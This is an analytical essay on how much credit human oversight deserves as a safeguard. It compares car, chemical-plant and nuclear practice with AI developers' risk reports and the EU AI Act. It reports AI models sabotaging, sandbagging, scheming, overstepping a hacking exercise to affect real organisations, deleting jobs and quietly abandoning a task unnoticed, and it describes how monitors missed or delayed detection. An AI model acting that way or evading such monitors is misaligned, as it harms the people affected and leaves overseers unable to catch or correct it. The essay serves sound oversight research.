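# Counting human intervention as a safeguard when AI outpaces its overseers

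## How cars, chemical plants and nuclear plants put a person into the risk rating

For decades, engineers in the car, chemical and nuclear industries have lowered a hazard's rating when they expect a person to notice the failure and stop it. The amount by which they lower the rating is the credit they give that person. Carmakers express this credit as a class on a four-step scale, chemical companies express it as a probability, and nuclear regulators base it on the time available to act. The rules differ because the machines and the people in charge of them differ.

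### Cars: the driver as a class

ISO 26262 is the international standard for hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure, which goes up to E4 (high probability), describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability describes how likely the driver or other people nearby are to avoid the harm once the failure has begun.

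The car standard accounts for the person through its controllability rating, which runs from C0 to C3. C0 means controllable in general. An annex gives rough percentages for the other classes. In C1, "simply controllable", at least 99 percent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm. In C2, "normally controllable", at least 90 percent can. In C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable, fewer than 90 percent can.

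The ratings combine to give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A up to D, and a higher level requires the manufacturer to design and test more rigorously. QM, for "quality management", is below A and requires only ordinary good engineering. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full table of combinations, in which the sum of the three class numbers determines the level: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

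Take a fault that makes the car steer by itself at motorway speed, with the highest severity and exposure, S3 and E4.

| Controllability | People who can usually avoid the harm | Sum | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | fewer than 90% | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |
| C2 | at least 90% | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| C1 | at least 99% | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |

If the engineers give the driver no credit, the steering electronics must meet level D. If they judge that nine drivers in ten would hold the car in its lane, level C is enough. If they judge that ninety-nine in a hundred would, the requirement drops to B, the level that Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate with failed brake lights and rear-view cameras. The electronics are no more reliable at the lower levels, and the fault is just as dangerous to a driver who fails to react. In rarer situations, the credit can take a hazard out of the scheme altogether.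 At S3 and E2, the same two steps lower the requirement from B to A and then to QM.

Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, traces controllability classes such as C1 to DRIVE, a set of European research projects of the early 1990s that sorted hazards into five categories from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable". A later project, CAST, tested some of these hazards in a vehicle simulator and found that the results correlated with ratings made beforehand at a desk. Experts who know the feature and have long experience of how cars handle still often assign the class. Monkhouse accepts this as workable in a mature industry whose user interface has stayed fairly stable for a century.

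That defence rests on assumptions about the driver, which Monkhouse lists. The driver is always in control and responsible, and is part of the control loop, so stays aware of the road and of any change in how the car responds. When a system fails, it can shut off, because the driver is there to carry on. Engineers also limit the fault so that a driver can cope with it, which means the driver gets credit for handling a particular fault of a particular size. In one of Monkhouse's example targets, an engine fault must not accelerate the car by more than 1.5 metres per second squared beyond what the driver has demanded, for longer than one second. Monitoring software enforces the limit.

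### Cars with nobody driving

The controllability class depends on having a driver to assess. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, examine what removing the driver means for parts that have no role in automated driving. These parts have the same functions and fail in the same ways whether or not a person is driving. Without a driver, though, analysts must either treat every failure as uncontrollable or depart from the standard. In the steering example, treating every failure as uncontrollable raises the risk rating from B to D. Shah and Ibarra want a new definition of controllability that covers vehicles with and without drivers, but they admit this is difficult because the definition must keep the principles of the old one to avoid introducing unintended risks.

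Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), half of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, make a more detailed proposal in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. They split controllability into two parts, each with four classes. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a minimal-risk condition before the fault causes harm. "Predictability" is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they must commit to their own move. The combined class is the transferability class plus a penalty of one or two steps if the vehicle's behaviour is hard to anticipate, with a ceiling of 3. A truck that has a reliable fallback (T1) but is sometimes misread by other drivers (P2) would therefore be rated C2.

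Most of this replaces credit for the human with credit for the machine. The driver gets no credit, and evidence about the fallback alone must justify the class. Shinde and colleagues reject any class that comes without a sample size, a definition of failure and the lower confidence bound of the success rate. They also distinguish the fallback as designed from the one the vehicle can achieve on a given stretch of road, where the shoulder may be blocked. Engineers who have used a fallback to lower the requirement cannot, as a rule, also present it as the measure that satisfies the requirement. The rule for combining the classes is only illustrative, and the scheme is a recommendation to the standards body, so for now the official class still presupposes a driver.

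Designers who automate a vehicle may not know where its original safety analysis took credit for a human driver. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Safe Autonomy, 2019), by the engineers Koopman, Kane and Black, describes a company that fits a self-driving kit to a conventional vehicle. The vehicle's makers had lowered the requirements on many parts because they expected a competent driver to cope with failures. The driver would press harder on the brake pedal if the power assistance failed, hold the car straight after a tyre burst, pump the brakes on a slick road if the anti-lock mechanism timed out, or steer to a stop in the dark if the headlights failed at speed. The kit must now do all of this. If its designers cannot see the original analysis, they may have no practical way to find out everything the driver was expected to do. The paper advises them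 to run a new hazard analysis on the base vehicle and to treat every defect reported on comparable production cars as something that can happen.

A risk rating can also include credit for a driver who is no longer paying attention. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm rated the unintended activation of a hands-off driving feature, in which the system steers. Because the driver remains responsible, they classed the safety goal as QM, with no safe state required. (A safe state is a condition a system can enter without human help in which it can do no further serious harm.) They then separately analyzed the hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the car misjudges its surroundings, and found a potentially severe one. The system could wrongly classify the road as suitable and prompt the driver to let go of the wheel. Controllability depends on what a driver with hands in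 lap can do in the next few seconds, not on who is legally responsible.

### Chemical plants: one chance in ten

Process engineers express the same credit as a number. In layer of protection analysis, the analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of an initial failure by the probability that each protective layer fails when the plant needs it, then compares the product with the frequency the company will tolerate. In an example from Kenexis's training slides, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a control loop fails once in ten years. An operator who should respond to the alarm fails one time in ten, and so does a check valve. The accident frequency is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in a thousand years. If the company tolerates one in ten thousand, it must reduce the frequency by another factor of 10.

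Without credit for the operator, the gap becomes a factor of 100. In the same slides, that means moving from a shutdown system with one sensor and one valve to a typical design with two of each. Crediting the operator therefore saves money, so there is always some pressure to do it.

The conditions for counting human intervention as a safeguard are well established. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) set them out in detail in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* ("IPL" stands for independent protection layer). All three are consultants at a firm that has copyrighted its own method of validating human safeguards. They favour using operators, arguing that a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. Their practical advice therefore deserves somewhat less weight, but the core criteria come from 2015 guidelines of the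 Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body.

To count as a safeguard, a human response must first be independent of the event's cause and of the other safeguards. An operator whose own mistake started the event gets no credit for correcting it, since the fatigue, distraction or bad instructions behind the mistake are probably still there. An alarm gets no credit if it runs through a control system that the analyst has already counted as a layer. Bridges and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a set of storage spheres that feed a plant, where the hazard is that operators fail to switch away from a sphere that is running low. The ordinary level gauge and its alarm get no credit because they are part of the cause. A separate pair of level transmitters, with their own alarm and more than 60 minutes in which to switch tanks, can get credit, but only if the plant has written the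 response into a troubleshooting guide and has every operator practise it once a year.

An operator can also lack independence from other safeguards in less obvious ways. Colin Chambers of the UK safety regulator's laboratory reviewed the analyses that fuel storage companies submitted after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives three reasons the regulator refuses to credit an operator as a protection layer: the operator acts through equipment that belongs to another layer, relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or has other demands on their time. Chambers also found that companies often claimed credit for detecting a hazard alone, although a complete layer must also decide on a response and carry it out. Many of the analyses were desk studies that didn't properly examine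 the operator's tasks, and they tended to overestimate human reliability.

The response must also fit into the time available, which in a plant is a matter of physics. Engineers calculate the interval from the moment a measurement crosses its limit to the point of no return, and they do so, in the words of Bridges and colleagues, "independent of any hoped-for human response". The time to detect the deviation, the time to decide and the time to act must together fit inside it. If the only detection is an operator walking a round every four hours, detection alone takes at least four hours. For the decision, analysts do not estimate; they enter a fixed 5 minutes for an unambiguous alarm in a simple process and 10 minutes where a complex unit needs diagnosis. (Those figures descend from older curves of diagnosis reliability against time.)

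Several minimums apply on top of this sum. Bridges and colleagues want more than 5 minutes if the operator can deal with the problem from the control room, and more than 10 if someone must go out into the plant. Below 15 minutes, expert opinion is not enough to justify the credit, and the site must calculate or measure the failure probability. The same applies if the response has no explicit instructions, involves several people in an emergency, or gives no feedback that it is working. The Kenexis slides give a minimum of about 20 minutes. These are practitioners' rules of thumb, and their spread suggests that the right value is not firmly known.

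If the operator would have to diagnose a novel situation, the method gives no credit for the response, however much time there is. This holds even though the operator's ingenuity may well save the plant. An operator earns credit for following a response written in advance to an alarm set in advance.

When all the conditions hold, the analyst usually assigns the operator a failure probability of 0.1, a risk-reduction factor (one divided by the failure probability) of 10. A site can adjust an estimate with multipliers for stress, fatigue or poor procedures, but the analyst gives the operator no credit if the result is worse than 0.1, and still claims only 0.1 if it is better or the crew passes every drill. The site must keep records that support the figure, and auditors check them after the first year and typically every five years after that. Bridges and colleagues reject the idea, held by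 some organisations, that a written procedure and a training course are enough to claim 0.1.

Actual practice has been looser. The safety consultancy exida surveyed more than 200 practitioners around the world about how much risk reduction they typically claimed for an operator's response to an alarm. Stauffer's *Industry Benchmark Survey on Alarms as Safeguards and Independent Protection Layers (IPLs)* reports that 10 percent claimed none, about 35 percent claimed a factor between 1 and 10, and 43 percent claimed the standard factor of 10. The conference abstract for the same survey, *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), reports that company policies ranged from allowing no credit to allowing a factor of 100.

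Under *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, a company may claim that an alarm and the operator who responds to it reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 as a low-integrity function. A company that claims more must treat the sensor, the alarm, the person and the valve as one safety instrumented system and meet the much more demanding standard for such systems.

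### Nuclear plants: no credit at the start

Nuclear regulators instead specify how long a plant must stay safe after a fault without human action. In the United Kingdom, this is about 30 minutes. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, calls for automatic systems that can carry the plant through that period, with enough cooling water, for example, that nobody needs to open a valve. International Atomic Energy Agency guidance gives the examples of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

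Under the rule, a safety case may not claim any operator action before minute 30, even if analysts estimate that the crew needs only 12 minutes to detect a fault, diagnose it and plan a response. If the estimate is 40 minutes, the safety case may claim action only from minute 40. The crew must then finish the action while the safety system can still bring the plant to a safe condition. Operators may do useful things earlier, such as starting a safety system by hand or restoring one that has failed, but the design must prevent them from switching off a system that is working correctly. The Western European regulators' association counts the time from the initiating event, while ONR, the British regulator, counts it from the moment the control room receives an indication.

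ONR reasons that people are most likely to err just after the onset, when they face many alarms at once and do not yet understand what has happened. The 30-minute figure is a design principle meant to make designers build automatic systems large enough that early human action does not matter. According to an appendix to the guide, it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

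The American limits began even more casually, as a "ten-minute rule" that designers and regulators used by habit. *Safety Related Operator Action*, a late-1970s study by Bott and Haas at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found no written statement of the rule or basis for it. A committee had set out in 1973 to turn it into a standard. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission voted against the first draft because it wanted more automation, and it suggested margins as long as an hour. The 1976 draft allowed 10 minutes for the milder accidents and 20 for the more serious ones. Its writers recognised that the available data could not justify those values, but they wanted a consistent rule to replace case-by-case argument.

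Later data only partly supported the draft. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, ran 24 groups of operators through ten exercises in a control room simulator. Response times mostly fell within the draft's limits, but they did not vary systematically with the severity of the event, which the draft had used to set those limits. Limited data also suggested that operators omitted more than 5 percent of actions.

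The finished standard, ANS-58.8, kept the structure. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give its values as 5, 10 or 20 minutes for diagnosis, depending on how rare the event is, plus an allowance for the action and one minute for each manipulation. The total for a single manipulation is 7, 14 or 26 minutes. Lee and colleagues, engineers at a Korean plant designer, think a flat 30 minutes is too conservative. They cite a break in the pipe that draws coolant off the reactor, for which Korean analyses assumed no operator action for 30 minutes, while regulators had accepted 10 minutes for the American reference design. Their case relies on ANS-58.8, but the US regulator's own expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advised in 1995 against using the standard to settle the question of operator action, because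 its technical basis was not available for review. In *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), the committee reported that this concern still stood. A revised edition of the standard remains current.

NRC's *Item B-17*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the question, helps explain the reluctance to count on trained, licensed staff. In 1982, the commission's analysts assumed that a practised operator would fail about once in 100 demands during the stressful early period, and an automatic safety control about once in 10,000. They chose these rates to rank the issue, and nobody had measured them, but they show how much more reliable the analysts considered automation.

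Nuclear plant owners have nonetheless counted operators as a safeguard in place of automatic equipment. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a growing number of plants that had done so, often without considering human performance. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, the emergency water intake could not deliver its design flow at low river levels. The owner planned to have operators shut off non-essential cooling loads after an earthquake. The plan assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would last at least an hour, giving them time to act. At Salem in New Jersey, a new procedure gave operators 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling supply, which took more than ten manual actions. The owner had tested crews on a simulator that could not reproduce the worst case, a valve that fails to close. The NRC rejected both justifications and took enforcement action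 over Prairie Island.

ONR's guide allows that a crane driver might be credited much sooner than the 30-minute rule would permit, because the driver is already at the controls, the faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. Those conditions also partly explain why carmakers can credit a driver within seconds while a reactor crew gets no credit for half an hour. A driver with hands on the wheel is in a similar position to the crane driver, but one whose car has been steering itself for an hour is closer to the reactor crew, who must first work out what is going on.

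### What carries over to AI

All three industries limit the credit they give for human intervention. A driver can lower a requirement by two levels at most, unless the engineers class the event as controllable in general. An operator at a chemical plant normally counts for a factor of 10, and a reactor crew gets no credit in the first half hour. The person must also be present, ready and equipped to act. Most importantly, the credit applies to a person's response to a named failure. If an AI developer writes only that "a human reviews the system's actions", a process engineer could not yet give credit for it, because the statement doesn't name a failure.

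Much of this discipline applies directly to AI oversight. The overseer is the person expected to notice an AI system's failures and stop or correct them, and an assessor decides how much credit that person deserves. The assessor can demand a written response for each failure, count each person once, and refuse credit where there is too little time to detect the problem, decide and act. The independence rule applies because an overseer who judges an AI agent's work by the agent's own summary is like an operator whose alarm runs through the failed controller. Koopman's warning applies too, since a company that replaces an employee with an AI system also loses the rescues that the employee made without anyone recording them. Following the nuclear approach, designers could aim for a system that can hold itself in a safe state until people have understood the problem. The easiest human role to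 credit may be one like the crane driver's, where the signal is plain and the only action is to stop.

The numbers are harder to apply to AI. The percentages behind C1 and C2 describe drivers as a population, using controls that hardly changed in a hundred years, whereas a new AI model can change an overseer's task within months. The response times used in nuclear plants were conventions even in that industry. A chemical plant's time limit depends on how fast a tank fills, which an engineer can calculate, but an AI agent's pace depends on the model, its tools and how many copies are running. An AI agent could also misreport its state, which a tank cannot do. The process industry gives credit for human intervention only if someone has foreseen the fault and set an alarm for it, and gives none for diagnosing a new fault. Many of the failures that people worry about in advanced AI are new and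 trigger no alarm, so human intervention would get no credit for catching them under this rule.

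## Finding the credit in AI safety frameworks and risk reports

AI developers seldom give human overseers a class or a number. Their safety frameworks set out what they will do as their models become more capable, and their risk reports assess the danger from the models they already have. These documents are mostly prose, but developers still credit human oversight in any conclusion that would be worse if nobody were watching. A reader can find this credit by removing the overseers from the argument and checking which ratings still follow.

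Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains an unusually open example. One danger it covers is sabotage, in which an AI model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes two hypothetical situations. In the first, models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and work only where "humans are heavily involved in reviewing and iterating on their work", and Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely. In the second, models routinely do major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, and serious harm becomes "highly plausible".

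Some of the difference between "very unlikely" and "highly plausible" is credit for human review. An assessor can't tell how much, because the models in the first situation are also less capable. Measuring it would require a third case, in which capable models work under heavy review. Neither situation matched Anthropic's own, in which staff were using Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, both with and without a human operator.

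### People who approve a release and people who watch a running model

A framework can mention people often without relying on any of them to stop a failure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches either one, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and advises the company's leadership. These people help decide whether to release a model, but they aren't monitoring it when it later fails, so their review gets no credit as a response to a failure.

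Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies more on automation. For models that might learn to deceive their developers, the 2025 versions propose starting with an automated monitor of the model's written reasoning. Somebody still has to respond when the monitor raises an alarm, so any credit for the monitor implicitly includes that person's response. Neither company's framework gives a failure rate for the people involved or a deadline for them to act.

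Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic produces a new risk report every three to six months. These reports describe the company's monitoring and response in much more detail than a framework does, so they are the better place to look for the credit.

Security teams meet a cruder form of this credit in scoring schemes for AI agents. OWASP, a software security foundation, has drafted one in which autonomy is one of the factors that raise an agent's risk score, so an agent that must ask a person before acting will tend to score lower. But the score drops by the same amount whether the approver reads the requests or simply accepts them all. Before accepting the lower score, an assessor should ask how many requests the approver gets in a day and how many they have refused.

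### Two factors that share their evidence

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind, came out in October 2025 and put the risk at very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached the same rating. In both, most of the argument concerns the model. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 very probably had no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently. It was less sure that the model never took on a dangerous goal in some narrow setting, and it relied on its safeguards to deal with that remaining risk. Monitoring and response are therefore credited with catching what the tests of the model's character may have missed.

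By April the structure was more explicit. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, separates the chance that the model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. In process engineering, these correspond to the frequency of an initiating failure and the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safeguard does not work when someone needs it. Anthropic expresses both in words, not numbers.

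Multiplying two such factors is safe only if they are independent. Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", but it uses one of them, tests of whether the model can act covertly, for both factors. If those tests underestimate the model, the company will have been too optimistic about both the model's intentions and its own ability to catch it. An assessor who has given credit for each factor separately would then have to withdraw the credit for both.

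Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged these errors tolerable for this model but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. The April document repeats the two hypothetical situations from February, but where models work with little oversight, the harm is now only "higher" instead of "highly plausible". This wording is too vague to measure the value of human review.

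### The August chain

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most important are Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, both of which staff use heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The category formerly called sabotage is now called "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment here roughly means that a model's internal processing is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles its developer gave it, and could affect what it does.

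For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

The human credit is in the last factor. A fraction of 0.1 would give Anthropic's monitors and staff together the same credit as a chemical plant's operator. Anthropic gives verbal grades instead. It considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" where it already knows of the misalignment, or where the misalignment appears only in particular contexts. For a hidden misalignment that affects most of the model's behaviour, it lowers the grade to "somewhat likely". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that it is useful, because nobody knows how to measure the terms. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also rejects the "somewhat likely" grade, arguing that if such a misalignment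 exists, it has already escaped detection, so the company has probably not mitigated it.

The most detailed argument for the last factor concerns reversible threats inside the company, meaning harms that staff could still undo after discovering them. One example might be a hidden weakness that a model writes into code. The argument has four steps, and each matters only if the one before it holds.

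| Link | What has to be true | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | A model that could cause such harm would try many times | The model's behaviour |
| Monitored surface | Many of the attempts happen where Anthropic is monitoring | Staff decisions about what to log and sample |
| Detection | Anthropic recognises at least one attempt | AI monitors first, then human reviewers |
| Mitigation | Anthropic limits or reverses the harm in time | Mainly people |

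The other links can be weak because of the first. Even a monitor that detects few attempts will probably detect one eventually if the model keeps trying. Anthropic's staff also don't have to act within seconds, because the monitoring takes place after the event. This works only while the harm remains reversible. For irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, the first successful attempt may be enough to cause the harm, so Anthropic has to make a separate argument.

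People first affect the chain when they decide what to monitor. An employee's unmonitored agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out only from the deletion itself. In a longer failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations with its models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog commentary from a security perspective, puts the traffic at about 133 million exchanges involving some 50,000 people. A single setting switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so human reviewers had no cases to look at. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The outage still plainly violated independence, because one cause removed both the automatic safeguard and the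 human one behind it.

Humans do only part of the detection. According to ai.rud.is, AI monitors read samples of the company's internal traffic, a second automated stage removes false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reach researchers for manual review. The researchers can dismiss a false alarm or recognise that a flagged case is serious, but they can do nothing about an attempt that the monitors never flagged. An analyst should therefore count the monitors and the reviewers as one safeguard, as the British regulator counts a sensor, an alarm and an operator as one system.

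Employees who notice something odd in their ordinary work offer a more independent check. Anthropic listed this informal monitoring among its safeguards in February, and in August it relied on something similar against "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model quietly holds back effort on safety research across many tasks. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's argument that a moderate slowdown would do no critical harm, that a severe one would be obvious at the level of the project, and that researchers remain engaged and sceptical of what the models produce.

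In one of Anthropic's own experiments, this kind of informal check worked, but it took three days. The company had set several Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. One agent became uneasy about the task, stopped looking for new techniques and wrote its decision in a notebook that the agents shared. Others followed. The automatic scores looked normal, and researchers found out only when someone thought progress was slow and opened the notebook. The delay did no great damage here, but the agents had written their reasons in plain language and nobody had read them until then. Credit for sceptical researchers should depend on how often they look at the work itself, which a general statement that they are engaged doesn't establish.

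### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low". It concluded that its claims together still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because its uncertainty had grown, mainly after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and adds that the company's own argument already required it. One component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, is rated "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

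The incident that weighed most took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published the August report. The runs are mainly evidence about the first factor, how likely a model is to attempt something harmful.

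Other incidents are relevant to detection. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet by mistake, and disclosed three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first pass covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

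So the company can find such events when it looks hard, which gives the third link some support. But about seven months passed before the January incident was discovered, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic began the first search only after events at OpenAI. He also questions whether dangerous attempts would stand out from the smaller misbehaviour that staff already see and tolerate. Detection this slow may be good enough for harms that are still reversible after seven months, so an assessor should include the delay in the chain and give credit only for those harms.

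Readers can't tell from the change of rating whether Anthropic now trusts its monitors and staff less. The company's stated reason is greater uncertainty overall, and a one-word rating of the total doesn't show which factor changed. If Anthropic rated the unmitigated fraction separately each time, outsiders could track the credit it gives human intervention from one report to the next.

METR's reviews supply some of the missing scrutiny, though its access varied. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating of "very low" in the February report's section on AI automating research. For the August report, METR had extensive non-public data on the same subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was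 low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The misalignment section, which contains the four-link chain, was checked less thoroughly. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither. Reviewers with that access can judge whether the argument is coherent, but they can't find out how often the monitors and researchers miss something. A direct test would be stronger evidence. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member ran one, spending three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring pipeline, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

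### Google DeepMind's missing evidence

The credit in Google DeepMind's best-known safety case is harder to see. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company published this case in 2025 to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model needs the stealth of a top human and a basic understanding of its own situation to do such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

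The requirement for top human stealth comes from the premise that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs, it should also stop a clumsy AI. Without that premise, a model could do badly on every stealth test and still be dangerous. The conclusion therefore depends on ordinary managers, code reviewers and security staff, although the tests measure only the model.

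*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. The reviewers report that Google DeepMind labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples" but supplied no formal threat model, worked examples, case studies or data. They found a short paragraph saying that oversight of employees has historically been sufficient, which they call an intuitive analogy.

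The reviewers also offer counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither case required stealth, because a single bad change passed through ordinary controls. The Knight loss is below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to refute the premise as worded. Because both events were accidents, they leave open how well ordinary oversight would stop deliberate sabotage.

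The reviewers applied the car standard's three scales. Severity was high because the safety case concerns severe harm. Exposure could be high if "internal deployment" extended to the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Google DeepMind had not specified which teams would use the model or who would oversee them. Controllability was "uncertain", and the company had recognised that a model might get around oversight. The reviewers concluded that these ratings together point toward high criticality, so the case needs correspondingly rigorous evidence. A car engineer who couldn't show that people would control the failure would have to rate controllability as C3, and the result would be level D.

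The review could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. The company clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part. It may hold better evidence about its internal oversight than it has published. Until outsiders can see some of that evidence, default oversight should get no credit in this argument.

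### When the law requires an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This applies whether or not a provider claims credit for the oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. They should also remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which the article calls automation bias.

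Those duties resemble the conditions that a chemical plant must meet before it credits an operator as a safeguard. But Article 14 sets no failure rate, no response time and no test that an overseer has to pass, so a company can comply without knowing how often its overseers miss an error. The article's most concrete rule requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

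The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so anyone relying on the article should check which date applies to the system in question.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate obligations since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, shows developers how to comply. Its safety chapter treats the level of human oversight as one influence on how dangerous a model is. It also gives developers two to fifteen days to report a serious incident to the authorities, depending on the harm. A developer who meets that deadline may still have been far too slow to stop the model.

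Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that mandates like Article 14 can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found from research on human judgment that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He argues that requiring them to try gives agencies a reason to adopt algorithms that are too flawed to use. In a risk rating, the mandate would create unearned credit for human oversight, which would then be used to justify the system. Green proposes that agencies show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

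Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often bears the responsibility despite having had little control, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. A company that can blame its overseer for a failure has less reason to check in advance whether the overseer could prevent one.

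Neither argument is a good reason to abolish the mandates. Without Article 14, a provider could sell a hiring system that nobody can override, and the employer's staff could not correct even an error they had noticed. Much of the article binds the provider, who must build the controls and explain the system's limits. These duties work against the shift of blame that worries Elish. Green's objection is strongest where a system gets a lower risk rating because the law requires human oversight. An assessor can prevent that without weakening the legal requirement for a person with the power to intervene, by rating the system as if that person were absent until someone has measured how often the intervention works.

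## Comparing the time available with the time a person needs

Human intervention counts as a safeguard only if the time needed is shorter than the time available, with a margin. The time available runs from the first sign a person could see to the last moment when a completed intervention would still prevent the harm. The time needed is the time the person takes to notice, decide and act, plus the time the action takes to work.

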